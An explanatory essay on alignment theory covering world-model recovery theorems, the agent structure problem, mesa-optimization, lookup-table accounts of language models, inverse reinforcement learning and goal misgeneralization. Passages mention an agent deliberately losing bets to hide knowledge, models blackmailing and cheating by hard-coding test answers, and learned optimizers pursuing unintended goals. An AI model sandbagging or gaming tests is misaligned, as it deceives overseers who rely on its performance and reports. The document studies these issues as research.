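The result for a failure rate of 0.9 depends on the agent being deterministic. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the blue and red buttons succeeds half the time whatever *r* is, and no policy can do more than twice as well. Its failure rate on these bets is therefore at most 0.5, but we can't learn anything about the door from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that a world model can still be recovered from agents that randomize, provided their failure rate is below one half. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. For a probability of 0.5, depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.2, the maximum error rises from 0.08 to 0.13.

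Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state of the environment. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof have no deadline. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as necessary. The robot only has to get the opening bet right, and Cifuentes remarks that this requires only the arithmetic to judge which alternative is more likely when it moves at random.

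So the proof relies much more on an agent's judgement of odds than on skilled movement. A robot that crosses a cluttered room well but bets badly on sticky doors doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because those bets are among the goals it must be competent at. Cifuentes suggests that the theorem might fail if goals had to be achieved quickly. It can also fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to hidden states. If every state looks the same to the agent, no observation distinguishes success from failure, so the agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

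The bets can be simpler than in the original proof. In the formal language, "at most 20 of 50 pushes succeed" must be written as a list of every order in which those successes and failures could occur. Cifuentes replaces it with a choice between two specific sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. If the robot would rather bet on one success than on three failures in a row, but prefers two failures in a row to one success, the door must open between 32% and 38% of the time. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks in proportion to log *n*/*n*, which is faster than 1/√*n* for deep goals. For imperfect agents, the proof again requires a failure rate below one half.

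### Average performance, memory and counterfactuals

No real agent is reliably competent at every goal in a large family. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret and allows the agent to randomize. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the agent can bet for or against it. Betting against it succeeds 20% of the time instead of 80%, so the agent loses 75% of its best possible chance of success, which is a regret of 0.75. If its average regret on such bets is 0.03, it chooses the wrong side at most 4% of the time, since 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03.

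When the agent sees the full state, Nayebi uses these bets to bound the average error over all transition probabilities. One part of the bound shrinks as the goals get deeper. Because of the weaker assumption, another part is proportional to the agent's average regret and doesn't shrink. An agent with low average error could still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

A single bet for or against an event reveals only whether the agent thinks the event is more or less likely than not. Nayebi shows that when the agent can't see the full state, two environments can have different probabilities even though the same side of every such bet is right in both. Offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this problem. An agent that prefers betting on the event to a 60% lottery, but not to a 70% one, acts as if the event's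 probability were between 60% and 70%. With enough lotteries and low enough average regret, one can use these choices to recover the probabilities of the future observations that the tests cover.

Competence can also require memory. Suppose the courier has passed the sign and now has to bet on whether the bridge is open. The road ahead looks the same whichever colour the sign showed, but the bridge is still 90% likely to be open after green and 20% after red. If she has forgotten the colour, she has to bet the same way in both cases. Her best policy is to always bet that the bridge is open, which is the correct bet if the sign was green but has a regret of 0.75 if it was red. If both colours are equally common, her average regret is 0.375. Any agent that does better must retain something that distinguishes the two histories. Nayebi proves this for any pair of histories that end in the same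 observation but require confident bets on opposite sides. The theorem doesn't require an agent to remember differences that its tasks never test.

Even perfect competence is not enough to determine *counterfactuals*, which are facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Suppose each of two drugs cures half of all patients. The same patients might respond to both drugs, or every patient might respond to exactly one. If a patient recovers after taking the first drug, the second would also have worked if the same patients respond to both, but not if every patient responds to exactly one.

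If doctors can give each patient only one drug and can't tell in advance who will respond, each policy can do equally well under two different accounts of what would have happened on the other drug, so success can't show which account is true. Nayebi notes that counterfactuals can be recovered when actions have no random effects, but in general this requires further assumptions about how chance affects different actions. This matters because judgements of harm and responsibility often depend on what would have happened otherwise.

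### How much one goal reveals

The theorems so far require competence at many goals or under many interventions. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much we learn about an environment from an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. The environment has *n* states and *m* actions, and the agent's policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. An observer knows the reward function and initially considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Learning the optimal policy then gives the observer exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

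With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies, and learning which one is optimal gives 20 bits of information about the environment. The proof relies on the symmetry between actions. If one policy turns left in some state where another turns right, swapping the effects of left and right in that state turns an environment where the first policy is optimal into one where the second is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties are too rare to affect this, so learning the optimal policy rules out all but one in 1,048,576 of the possible environments. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere, and for several ways of adding up rewards over time.

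Twenty bits is very little compared with the full environment, which has 360 independent transition probabilities. But it is the most that a policy of this kind could convey, since specifying one of four actions in each of ten states takes 20 bits. Harwood and colleagues have so far proved this only for optimal policies without memory or randomness.

A policy that takes the same action in all ten states also conveys 20 bits to an observer who knows that it is optimal for a particular reward, because it implies that this action is best in every state. The information comes from the policy and this knowledge together. Conant and Ashby treated the policy itself as the model, which is why a shutter that never moves could qualify. Extracting the environment from a policy requires knowing the goal, and recovering both from behaviour alone is harder.

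### What the theorems leave out about mechanism

A falling stone has only one action, so it makes no choices from which to extract a model. A thermostat that always responds to the same temperature in the same way fits Conant and Ashby's definition, but it can't pursue sequences of goals. A chess program contains the rules of chess, but the 2025 theorem can't establish this from its play, partly because the program pursues only one goal. Also, pawns never move backwards, so a game can't return to most earlier positions.

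The language model comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions because it accepts new goals in words. One could ask it to bet on whether more than five of the next twenty runs of an unreliable software test will fail, then vary the number to find the failure rate it expects. But it observes only part of its environment and can't undo some of its actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Its bets would be good evidence of particular probabilities it assigns, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that it has a complete world model.

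Even where the theorems apply, they don't show how an agent stores its world model or whether it uses one to plan. A robot that looks up the right button in a ready-made table, like the table of chess moves, makes the same bets as one that calculates the odds, so the same method extracts the same world model from both. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof establishes only that the information is in the policy, which leaves open whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one.

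An agent may also know more than its policy reveals, for example if it has an accurate model but plans badly. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe, which would be especially useful where an agent understands its environment better than its supervisors do. But the guarantee assumes that the agent is trying to win the bets. If an agent deliberately lost some of them, people could extract a false model, and they couldn't tell from a low score whether the agent lacked the knowledge or was hiding it.

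## Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internals

A robot that looks up its bets in a ready-made table can behave exactly like one that calculates them. The *agent structure problem* is whether such cases are exceptions, so that a system that reliably behaves like an agent probably has the internal design of one. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019, and a version John Wentworth described in 2022 made it better known.

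Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and said he didn't know what either term should mean. One architecture he had in mind has a world model and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. If we defined agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only this architecture can produce, the answer would be "yes", but only by definition.

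Wentworth asks more specifically whether a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as the system becomes larger or optimizes harder. Readers offered counterexamples such as a nuclear bomb and a computer set to release malware in 24 hours, which change distant objects without planning anything. But neither steers robustly, because the bomb does the same thing whatever surrounds it and the malware fails once somebody fixes the flaw it exploits. Evolution is a harder case, because it keeps adapting and it's unclear whether it has anything like a world model.

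Wentworth uses "search" to mean a part of the system that interacts with the rest only by taking in a problem and returning a plan, not a procedure that lists every possible action and checks each one. For example, a route planner can accept any start and destination. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first use the same method on the smaller problem of getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

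### Why the internals matter

*Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two programs that put any list in the same order by different steps. For sorting, the difference hardly matters beyond speed, because both work on every list. AI developers, however, see a system's behaviour only on the inputs they have tried, and its internal structure determines how it will behave on the rest.

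Suppose two robots solve 1,000 test mazes, one by following memorized routes and the other by searching for a route. In a new maze, the first gets lost, but the second still finds the exit. If the exit leads somewhere the robots' owners don't want them to go, only the second is likely to be a problem.

If the answer to the agent structure problem is mostly yes, developers could infer a minimum amount of agent structure from how well a system performs, which they already measure. If it is no, some systems perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. That seems right for new situations, but a system of memorized responses could still do great harm in the situations it covers.

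### Optimizers defined by internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal process. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The bottle cap was an awkward case for Yudkowsky and Flint because they defined optimization by its effects. Under the 2019 definition, the cap is not an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it and not by the cap itself.

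A chess program that looks ahead is clearly an optimizer, but a table of the same moves isn't, because it doesn't search. Falling stones and thermostats don't search either. A language model is harder to classify because it might search while computing a single word, only by writing out several options and comparing them, or not at all.

A system can also search without having much effect. A crude approximation of AIXI connected to cameras and motors would count as an optimizer even if it were far too slow to achieve anything.

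When training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*. They expect this to be more likely when a system has to handle many different situations. Training can work out good actions in advance, or it can produce a system that works them out when it needs them. In their toy model, training supplies *P* bits of optimization and there are *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a system that can do *x* bits of its own optimization costs *f*(*x*) bits, and training spreads the rest over all the situations. Each situation then receives

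(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose training supplies *P* = 1,000 bits of optimization. Putting *x* of those bits into search gives every situation *f*(*x*) = √*x* bits, and the remaining bits are divided equally among the situations. With two situations, the best choice is *x* = 1, which gives each situation 500.5 bits instead of the 500 it would get without search. With 1,000 situations, each gets only 1 bit without search, but about 32 if all the bits go into search. The model favours search because it assumes that no rule of thumb helps in more than one situation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions are questionable.

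Their other main argument is that search is compact. The full list of turns through one very long maze may take more space than a program that can solve any maze. A training procedure that favours short programs might therefore find the general solver, even if that one maze were the only training data.

Other factors make search less likely. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe, so search is unnecessary there. Search also takes time, so limits on computing time favour working things out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Because training usually improves a network in small steps, it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

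*Searching for Search* points out that the definition is incomplete because nobody knows exactly what counts as search. World models are no easier to define. One of Wentworth's readers described an agent that starts with a rough plan, samples guesses about the world, improves the plan against them and repeats. It would eventually reach the same plan as an agent that built a world model first, but its memory would not contain a complete world model.

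### The lookup table

A *giant lookup table* lists an action for every sequence of observations a system could receive. For any deterministic policy and any fixed length of time, some table behaves identically without a world model or search. This seems to refute the claim that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like internals.

Garrabrant replied that somebody has to pick the right lookup table out of a vast number of wrong ones, and that this may take an agent. He therefore claimed only that the agent-like architecture must be in the program, its causal history, or the process that brought it to our attention. This wider claim covers the lookup table but is much less useful for AI safety, because every trained network has an optimizer in its history, the training procedure, and developers want to know whether there is another one inside the network.

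Alex Altair of Dovetail proposed in 2024 to exclude lookup tables, which list an action for every possible sequence of observations, by their size. If each observation is a single bit, the table needs about a million rows for the 20th step alone, and more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe for the 300th. A program that computes its actions can stay the same length however long it runs.

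In Altair's loose formalism, a policy and an environment each have an internal state and exchange one bit at every step. We run every policy in every environment of some large class. The class must be diverse, because if it contained only mazes without loops, "keep to the left wall" would solve them all. We then keep only the policies that can be described in at most *n* bits and fall at most δ short of ideal performance after *t* steps. Each policy π also has a structure score between 0, perhaps for a lookup table, and 1, for an ideal agent. The hoped-for theorem says that every remaining policy satisfies

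struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*)

where ε approaches zero as *t* grows and δ shrinks. (Altair writes the limit with δ growing, which must be a slip, since δ measures how far performance falls short.) Anyone who knew a model's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

Nobody has proved this, and Altair doesn't call it a conjecture because he hasn't defined the structure score, the performance measure or the class of environments. The limit on length is also hard to set. If *n* is too small, no policy performs well, so *n* must be large enough to allow at least one agent. But a limit that allows an agent may also allow a long list of rules like "keep to the left wall", which is much shorter than a full table and still involves no search. A proof would have to use environments in which every such list eventually fails.

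### What finite automata have to contain

A research fellow at Dovetail has proved a small theorem in which a policy's performance implies something about its internal structure. The theorem uses a series of environments, each of which extends the one before and has a finite set of goals. A policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over all starting states and goals. Its robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments grow.

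The theorem assumes that policies are *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads the goal and the history so far one symbol at a time, moving from state to state, and takes the action assigned to the state it ends in. A lookup table here is a finite list of entries plus a default action for any input not listed.

Suppose each new environment adds ten tasks, and every task requires going left at least once and right at least once. A policy that repeats a single action never succeeds. A table with entries for 1,000 tasks may succeed at all of them, but it repeats its default action on every other task, so it never succeeds at more than 1,000. In general, a table can outperform the policy that always takes its default action by only a fixed amount, however large the environment becomes. A table therefore can't be more robust than every policy that repeats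 a single action.

Such a policy must take at least two different actions, each in response to infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many states can do this only by returning to states it has already visited, so both actions must depend on loops in its diagram. A table needs only one loop, at the default state where the machine stays once it has run past the table's entries. In the proof, the robust policy has at least two loops, one per action, but a single loop can produce both actions. For example, a machine might go left after an even number of symbols and right after an odd number.

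The loops let a policy use a pattern that many inputs share. They are a real structural feature, but even a machine that only tracks whether a count is odd or even has them, so their presence is much weaker evidence of agency than a world model or a search process would be. The theorem also concerns environments that grow without limit, so a system that runs for a limited time could still be a very large lookup table.

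### Selection theorems

Wentworth proposed in 2021 that researchers look for *selection theorems*, results about the kinds of agents that natural selection, training or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. He considered the theorems about consistent preferences and good regulators early examples. But he did not count them as progress on the agent structure problem, because they show only that a system behaves as if it had a certain design.

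Nayebi comes closer by also proving that an agent tested on several kinds of task must remember the information each kind requires. Suppose some histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with an 80% chance of being right. If the agent's average regret is 0.03 and half the tests are about repairs, it can confuse such histories in at most 16% of the repair tests. If only a tenth are, the limit rises to 80%, so good average performance guarantees little about rare tasks.

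Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but a single jumbled memory with no separate modules could satisfy the theorem. He also proved that if two agents have nearly zero regret on the same tests and remember nothing unnecessary, their memories must encode the same distinctions, perhaps under different labels. That would help researchers apply what they learn about one network to another, though real networks probably store a lot of unnecessary information.

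None of these results implies that a system must use search, because a table that looks up each action from the complete history can make every distinction the tests could require.

### Language models as tables of circuits

In March 2026, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* suggested that language models might be capable without being agents inside. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would pursue their goals ruthlessly, but saw little sign of this. The proposed explanation is that a model contains an enormous number of small circuits, each able to do only a few steps in sequence, and selects among them by fairly superficial features of the problem. One circuit's output can be another's input.

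As evidence, the author notes that models often try one strategy after another instead of forming a better plan from the details of a failure. Their misbehaviour, such as blackmail and cheating on tasks, also looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger scheme. If this account is right, developers might make a model safe by correcting or deleting bad circuits one by one, given enough computing power.

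The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits. These would be stored in *superposition*, meaning that the network represents more features than it has neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that for a broad class of problems, computing *m* features takes at least on the order of *m* log *m* parameters. If each circuit computes a separate feature and we ignore constant factors, a trillion parameters would allow only about 30 billion circuits, which is well below the guess but still far too many for people to inspect by hand.

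The best reply is that shallow parts can make up a deep whole. Logic gates are the shallowest circuits, but engineers can combine them into any program, including one that searches. One reader made this point and added that circuit-by-circuit corrections might work only on inputs like those in training. Another reader compared the circuits to human thoughts, which may come from crude mechanisms but achieve a lot together.

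Much of the discussion was about how circuits pass results along. The post treats the words a model writes as a bottleneck, since each carries only about ten bits. Readers pointed out that a model can also use its internal states from earlier words, which hold far more. But information can only move from lower layers to higher ones, so after about 100 layers it has to go through a written word. Long written reasoning lets a model take more steps than its layers alone allow, and the author concedes that this may make the whole argument moot.

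*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes the testable view that a model can do only tasks that closely resemble ones it trained on. If so, the rarity of a task, such as playing "chmess" (chess with slightly different rules), should predict failure better for models than for humans. The test needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the results. Otherwise, any success on a new task could count as proof that the task was similar to the training tasks.

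Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that studies of the models' internals challenge the idea that these models rely solely on superficial statistics. This rules out the crudest kind of lookup table, but the models could still use shallow circuits, since a small circuit can compute something general, such as addition on a clock face.

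### What a full theorem would need

A full theorem would need definitions of "world model" and "search process" that don't refer to behaviour. These definitions would have to exclude lookup tables but include agents whose modelling and planning are not cleanly separated. For a language model, they would also have to specify whether search that happens only in the model's written reasoning counts as part of the system.

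The environments would have to resemble the real world. Wentworth wants them to include hidden states, which rules out the fully visible worlds used in some theorems about recovering world models from policies. He would accept a proof in any framework that plausibly fits reality, but a disproof would have to work in all such frameworks. Rice's theorem wouldn't be enough, for instance, because it implies only that no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will do, and trained AI systems aren't arbitrary programs.

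The theorem would also have to apply to the systems that training produces. Altair's filter keeps every short policy that performs well, whereas training reaches only some of them, in small steps and with limited computing time. And the bound would have to be informative for a model of a particular size, because a guarantee that holds only as running time goes to infinity doesn't apply to any actual model.

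Even then, the theorem might show that a system searches but not what it searches for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may end up searching for doors or for red things. Both goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, and the difference appears only in a maze where the doors are blue and something else is red.

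## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Someone who watched the maze system throughout its training could not tell whether it was searching for doors or for red things. *Inverse reinforcement learning* attempts to answer such questions by starting with a policy and looking for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to a policy that earns a lot of reward. Engineers use the inverse method when they can demonstrate a task, such as driving, but can't write down a good reward function for it. Some safety researchers hope that AI systems could learn what people value in the same way.

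### One policy, many rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem formally in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their basic theorem. In a known environment, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_*a*)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P_π and P_*a* are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under the action *a*. The *discount* γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Each line of the inequality means that switching to *a* in one particular state wouldn't raise the expected total reward. Infinitely many reward functions can satisfy these conditions. A reward function that is zero everywhere always does, because every action then earns the same total.

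Some of this ambiguity about an agent's rewards is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no fixed scale or zero point. Other ambiguity matters because it leaves open what the agent would do in a new environment. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square *x*. It might care only about *x*, or also about square *y*, which lies on the way. An experimenter can test this by adding walls. If the agent now settles for *y* when *x* is 11 steps away and *y* is 4, it evidently cares about both.

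An experimenter who could design any environment would need few of them to measure an agent's rewards. If there are 1,024 states, she first lets the agent choose between pairs of states, and each environment halves the candidates for the most rewarding state. She finds the best state after ten environments and the worst after ten more. In every other state, she then lets the agent choose between staying there and a gamble on the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, as we did to find the courier's utility for a 20-minute trip. With ten more environments for these gambles, she can measure every reward to about one part in a thousand.

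Real experimenters can't change the laws of motion, so Amin and Singh also tried mazes in which they could move only the walls. Of the 100 squares, one had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. They proved that an experimenter who always picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. But all these results assume that the agent chooses perfectly.

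### The cake and the fruit

People don't choose perfectly, and their mistakes follow patterns. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore models a person as having two hidden parts, a reward function R and a *planner* *p*. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. It turns the reward function into a policy, *p*(R) = π, which is all an observer sees.

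Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Suppose somebody takes cake whenever she could have fruit. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest reward |
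| Perfectly irrational fruit-lover | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are |

More data can't reveal the person's values, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows their whole policy. Designing the environments doesn't help either, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the person's behaviour unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh's experimenter would measure the sizes of the fruit-lover's rewards precisely but get every sign wrong.

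Anyone who tries to help her without knowing what she values could serve her badly. Suppose an assistant has to bring her one of two desserts, and rewards can range from −1 to 1. The wrong dessert could give her 2 less reward than the right one, a shortfall called regret. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the evidence gives it at least half the worst possible regret.

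### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not favour the sensible planner and reward function over ridiculous hypotheses like the fruit-lover, even though it does favour "add 2" over a complicated formula for 2, 4, 6, 8.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits a policy also generates it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. All three explanations in the table come very close to this minimum. The cake-lover, for example, requires only a description of everything the person does and a short instruction to assign a reward of 1 to each action she takes and 0 to the rest. The same method works for a lifetime of complicated choices, and it makes every choice perfectly rational.

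The true pair also has a reversed twin of almost the same complexity, since reversing it takes only two minus signs. If the minus signs add ten bits in some programming language, a prior of 2^(−length) would make the true pair about a thousand times as probable as its twin. The twin could be shorter, and so more probable, in another language, and no observation would change the odds in either language.

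Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the three in the table. It has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to reproduce such details. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them. If all this took 1,000 extra bits, the prior would favour the absurd explanations by a factor of 2^1000.

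This part of the argument is less certain. A brain may contain something like a planner and a reward function, in which case the shortest description of a person's behaviour might refer to both. The true pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but it couldn't be much simpler, so choosing the simplest pair wouldn't identify it.

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These beliefs cannot come from observation alone. Levine similarly concludes that nobody can infer both goals and world models from behaviour without further assumptions.

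### Assumptions about mistakes

The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often. The *Boltzmann-rational* model uses the same formula as MEG for a single decision, but β is always positive, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. This rules out the irrational fruit-lover. Awkwardly, it also implies that a smoker who wants to quit, but smokes on most days, counts as wanting to smoke.

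Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong a model of someone's choices can be before it leads to the wrong reward function. An algorithm that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error. If a person who usually takes cake takes fruit once, the algorithm has to infer that she likes both equally. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more error. It finds a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

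Inferring how much a person values one thing relative to another is harder than inferring which option she prefers. Suppose a patient picks the better dessert 80% of the time and the better medicine 80% of the time. An algorithm using the Boltzmann model correctly infers which dessert and which medicine she wants. But the model treats equal error rates as equal stakes, so the algorithm also infers that the right medicine is not worth giving up a good dessert for. Skalse and Abate proved that, to rank all policies correctly, the model has to be exactly right except for the value of β.

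None of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount rate or is mistaken about how actions change the environment. If somebody takes a small cake today over a large one tomorrow, an algorithm that assumes she barely minds waiting will conclude that she prefers small cakes. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate rather arbitrarily. They expect small errors to do little harm, but they didn't prove it. Skalse and Abate (2024) add in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms assume a constant discount rate, whereas people seem to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. They think nobody will ever completely eliminate such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

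### Looking inside

Nobody thinks a chess program is trying to lose and failing every time, because its programmers wrote the function that scores positions, and the code shows that the search picks moves with high scores. Reading the code also distinguishes a program that compares its options from one that acts from habit. It can't rule out reversed labels, because a program that stores every score with a minus sign and picks the lowest plays the same moves. But we can define the program's goal as whatever its search pursues.

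That convention is good enough for many questions about dangerous machines. A system that reliably seizes resources is about as dangerous whether it wants them or wants to avoid them and always chooses the actions that serve its goals worst. The convention is much worse for learning what people value, since a person's planning can serve an addiction she wishes she didn't have. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is therefore a bigger obstacle to teaching machines human values than to finding out what a machine will pursue. Finding out what a machine will pursue is difficult because it requires predicting what the machine will do in situations where nobody has observed it, and a language model's goals can't simply be read from its code because nobody wrote them there.

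### Predicting an agent in a new setting

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer about a system's future choices from its past behaviour. They generously assume that the observer knows the system's utility function, and that the system maximizes expected utility using a causal world model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training.

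In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40% of patients already had that level, and A worked for all of them while B worked for half. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed, because hidden factors such as fitness may affect both blood pressure and recovery. So with the second drug, A might help anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and B anywhere from 20% to 80%. The AI could believe that A is worse than B by as much as 40 percentage points, or that B is worse than A by as much as 80, so nobody can tell from its behaviour which treatment it will choose.

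The prediction would be easy if the new situation had been common in training. Suppose 90% of patients in training had that blood pressure, and A worked for all of them and B for none. A's overall success rate would then be at least 90% and B's at most 10%, so the system would certainly choose A.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time:

| What the observer can assume | A could seem worse by at most | B could seem worse by at most |
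|---|---|---|
| The second drug fixes blood pressure, and the system learned the training environment perfectly | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The same, but the system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the system pursues a stand-in for recovery that is present in at least 90% of recoveries | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Something unknown raises the share of patients with that blood pressure to 90% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
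| Something unknown changes, with no data on the result | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row gives no information, because utilities here range from 0 to 1, and it applies regardless of what the system did in training. The ranges shrink if the observer has watched the system in several environments or knows some of the causal structure, such as a measured variable that accounts for the hidden link between blood pressure and recovery. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem covers the opposite extreme, where an observer who sees an agent respond well to every relevant intervention can recover its whole causal model, leaving far less uncertainty about how the agent will behave.

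### What values are about

All these methods assign rewards to states of the environment. But people rarely know the full state, and they describe what they want in terms of things like trees, friends and happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Wentworth calls these inferred quantities *latent variables*. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that human values are mostly about latent variables in people's world models, and that it is unclear what these variables correspond to in the world.

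Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is happy, though she will never find out. She wants the friend to actually be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with a cheerful letter that was convincingly forged. But her behaviour depends only on her estimates, and reveals nothing about how much she values things her choices can't affect.

An AI system that learned from people's judgements could go badly wrong. Wentworth imagines one that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They rank a world low if they notice mass graves in a news broadcast, and otherwise rank it like any other, so the system learns to keep mass killings out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences. Someone who lived before modern biology couldn't even have understood a proposal to edit genes.

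Some values may have no counterpart in the world. Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy. If an assistant adopts her world model, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses its own, her wish refers to nothing. Trees are an easier case because examining one helps predict what others are like, so even an alien with very different concepts would have reason to notice the pattern. Wentworth wants a general way to tell whether a latent variable corresponds to anything in the world, and to what, and considers the lack of one the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

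A single agent can face the same problem as it learns. Dovetail's *Values* describes an *ontological crisis*, in which a change to an agent's world model leaves its old values without a clear meaning. A person who wanted above all to preserve her "vital force" would have this crisis if she learned that it doesn't exist. An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its observations, but Dovetail considers this an impoverished kind of value.

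### Reward and learned values

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that AI developers still need to infer a system's goals even though they know the reward function they used in training. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner doesn't expect training to produce such agents.

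His argument applies to *policy-gradient* methods that don't learn a model of the environment. After an action *a* in a situation *s*, the simplest of these methods changes the network's settings in proportion to

reward × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

The second factor is the direction to adjust the settings to make that action more likely. Reward controls how far the settings move. It strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the action, and the network doesn't have to represent reward or even receive it as an input.

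According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the blogger Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The two positions partly concern different designs. AIXI, for instance, is designed to optimize reward. A system that learns to predict reward and plans with those predictions could also become a reward optimizer.

Some language models cheat, for example by writing the expected answers to a test into their code. Turner does not count this as evidence against his view, because finding an unintended way to do a task is different from seeking reward for its own sake. He is right about the difference, but a model whose goal is to pass tests and one whose goal is reward would both cheat in this way. Telling them apart would require offering the model a choice between passing a test and getting the reward.

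*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments of this kind on simpler systems. In one, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*. Under their formal definition, which uses Orseau and colleagues' test, it occurs when an agent earns little reward in the new setting but its behaviour is still easier to explain as an agent's than as a device's.

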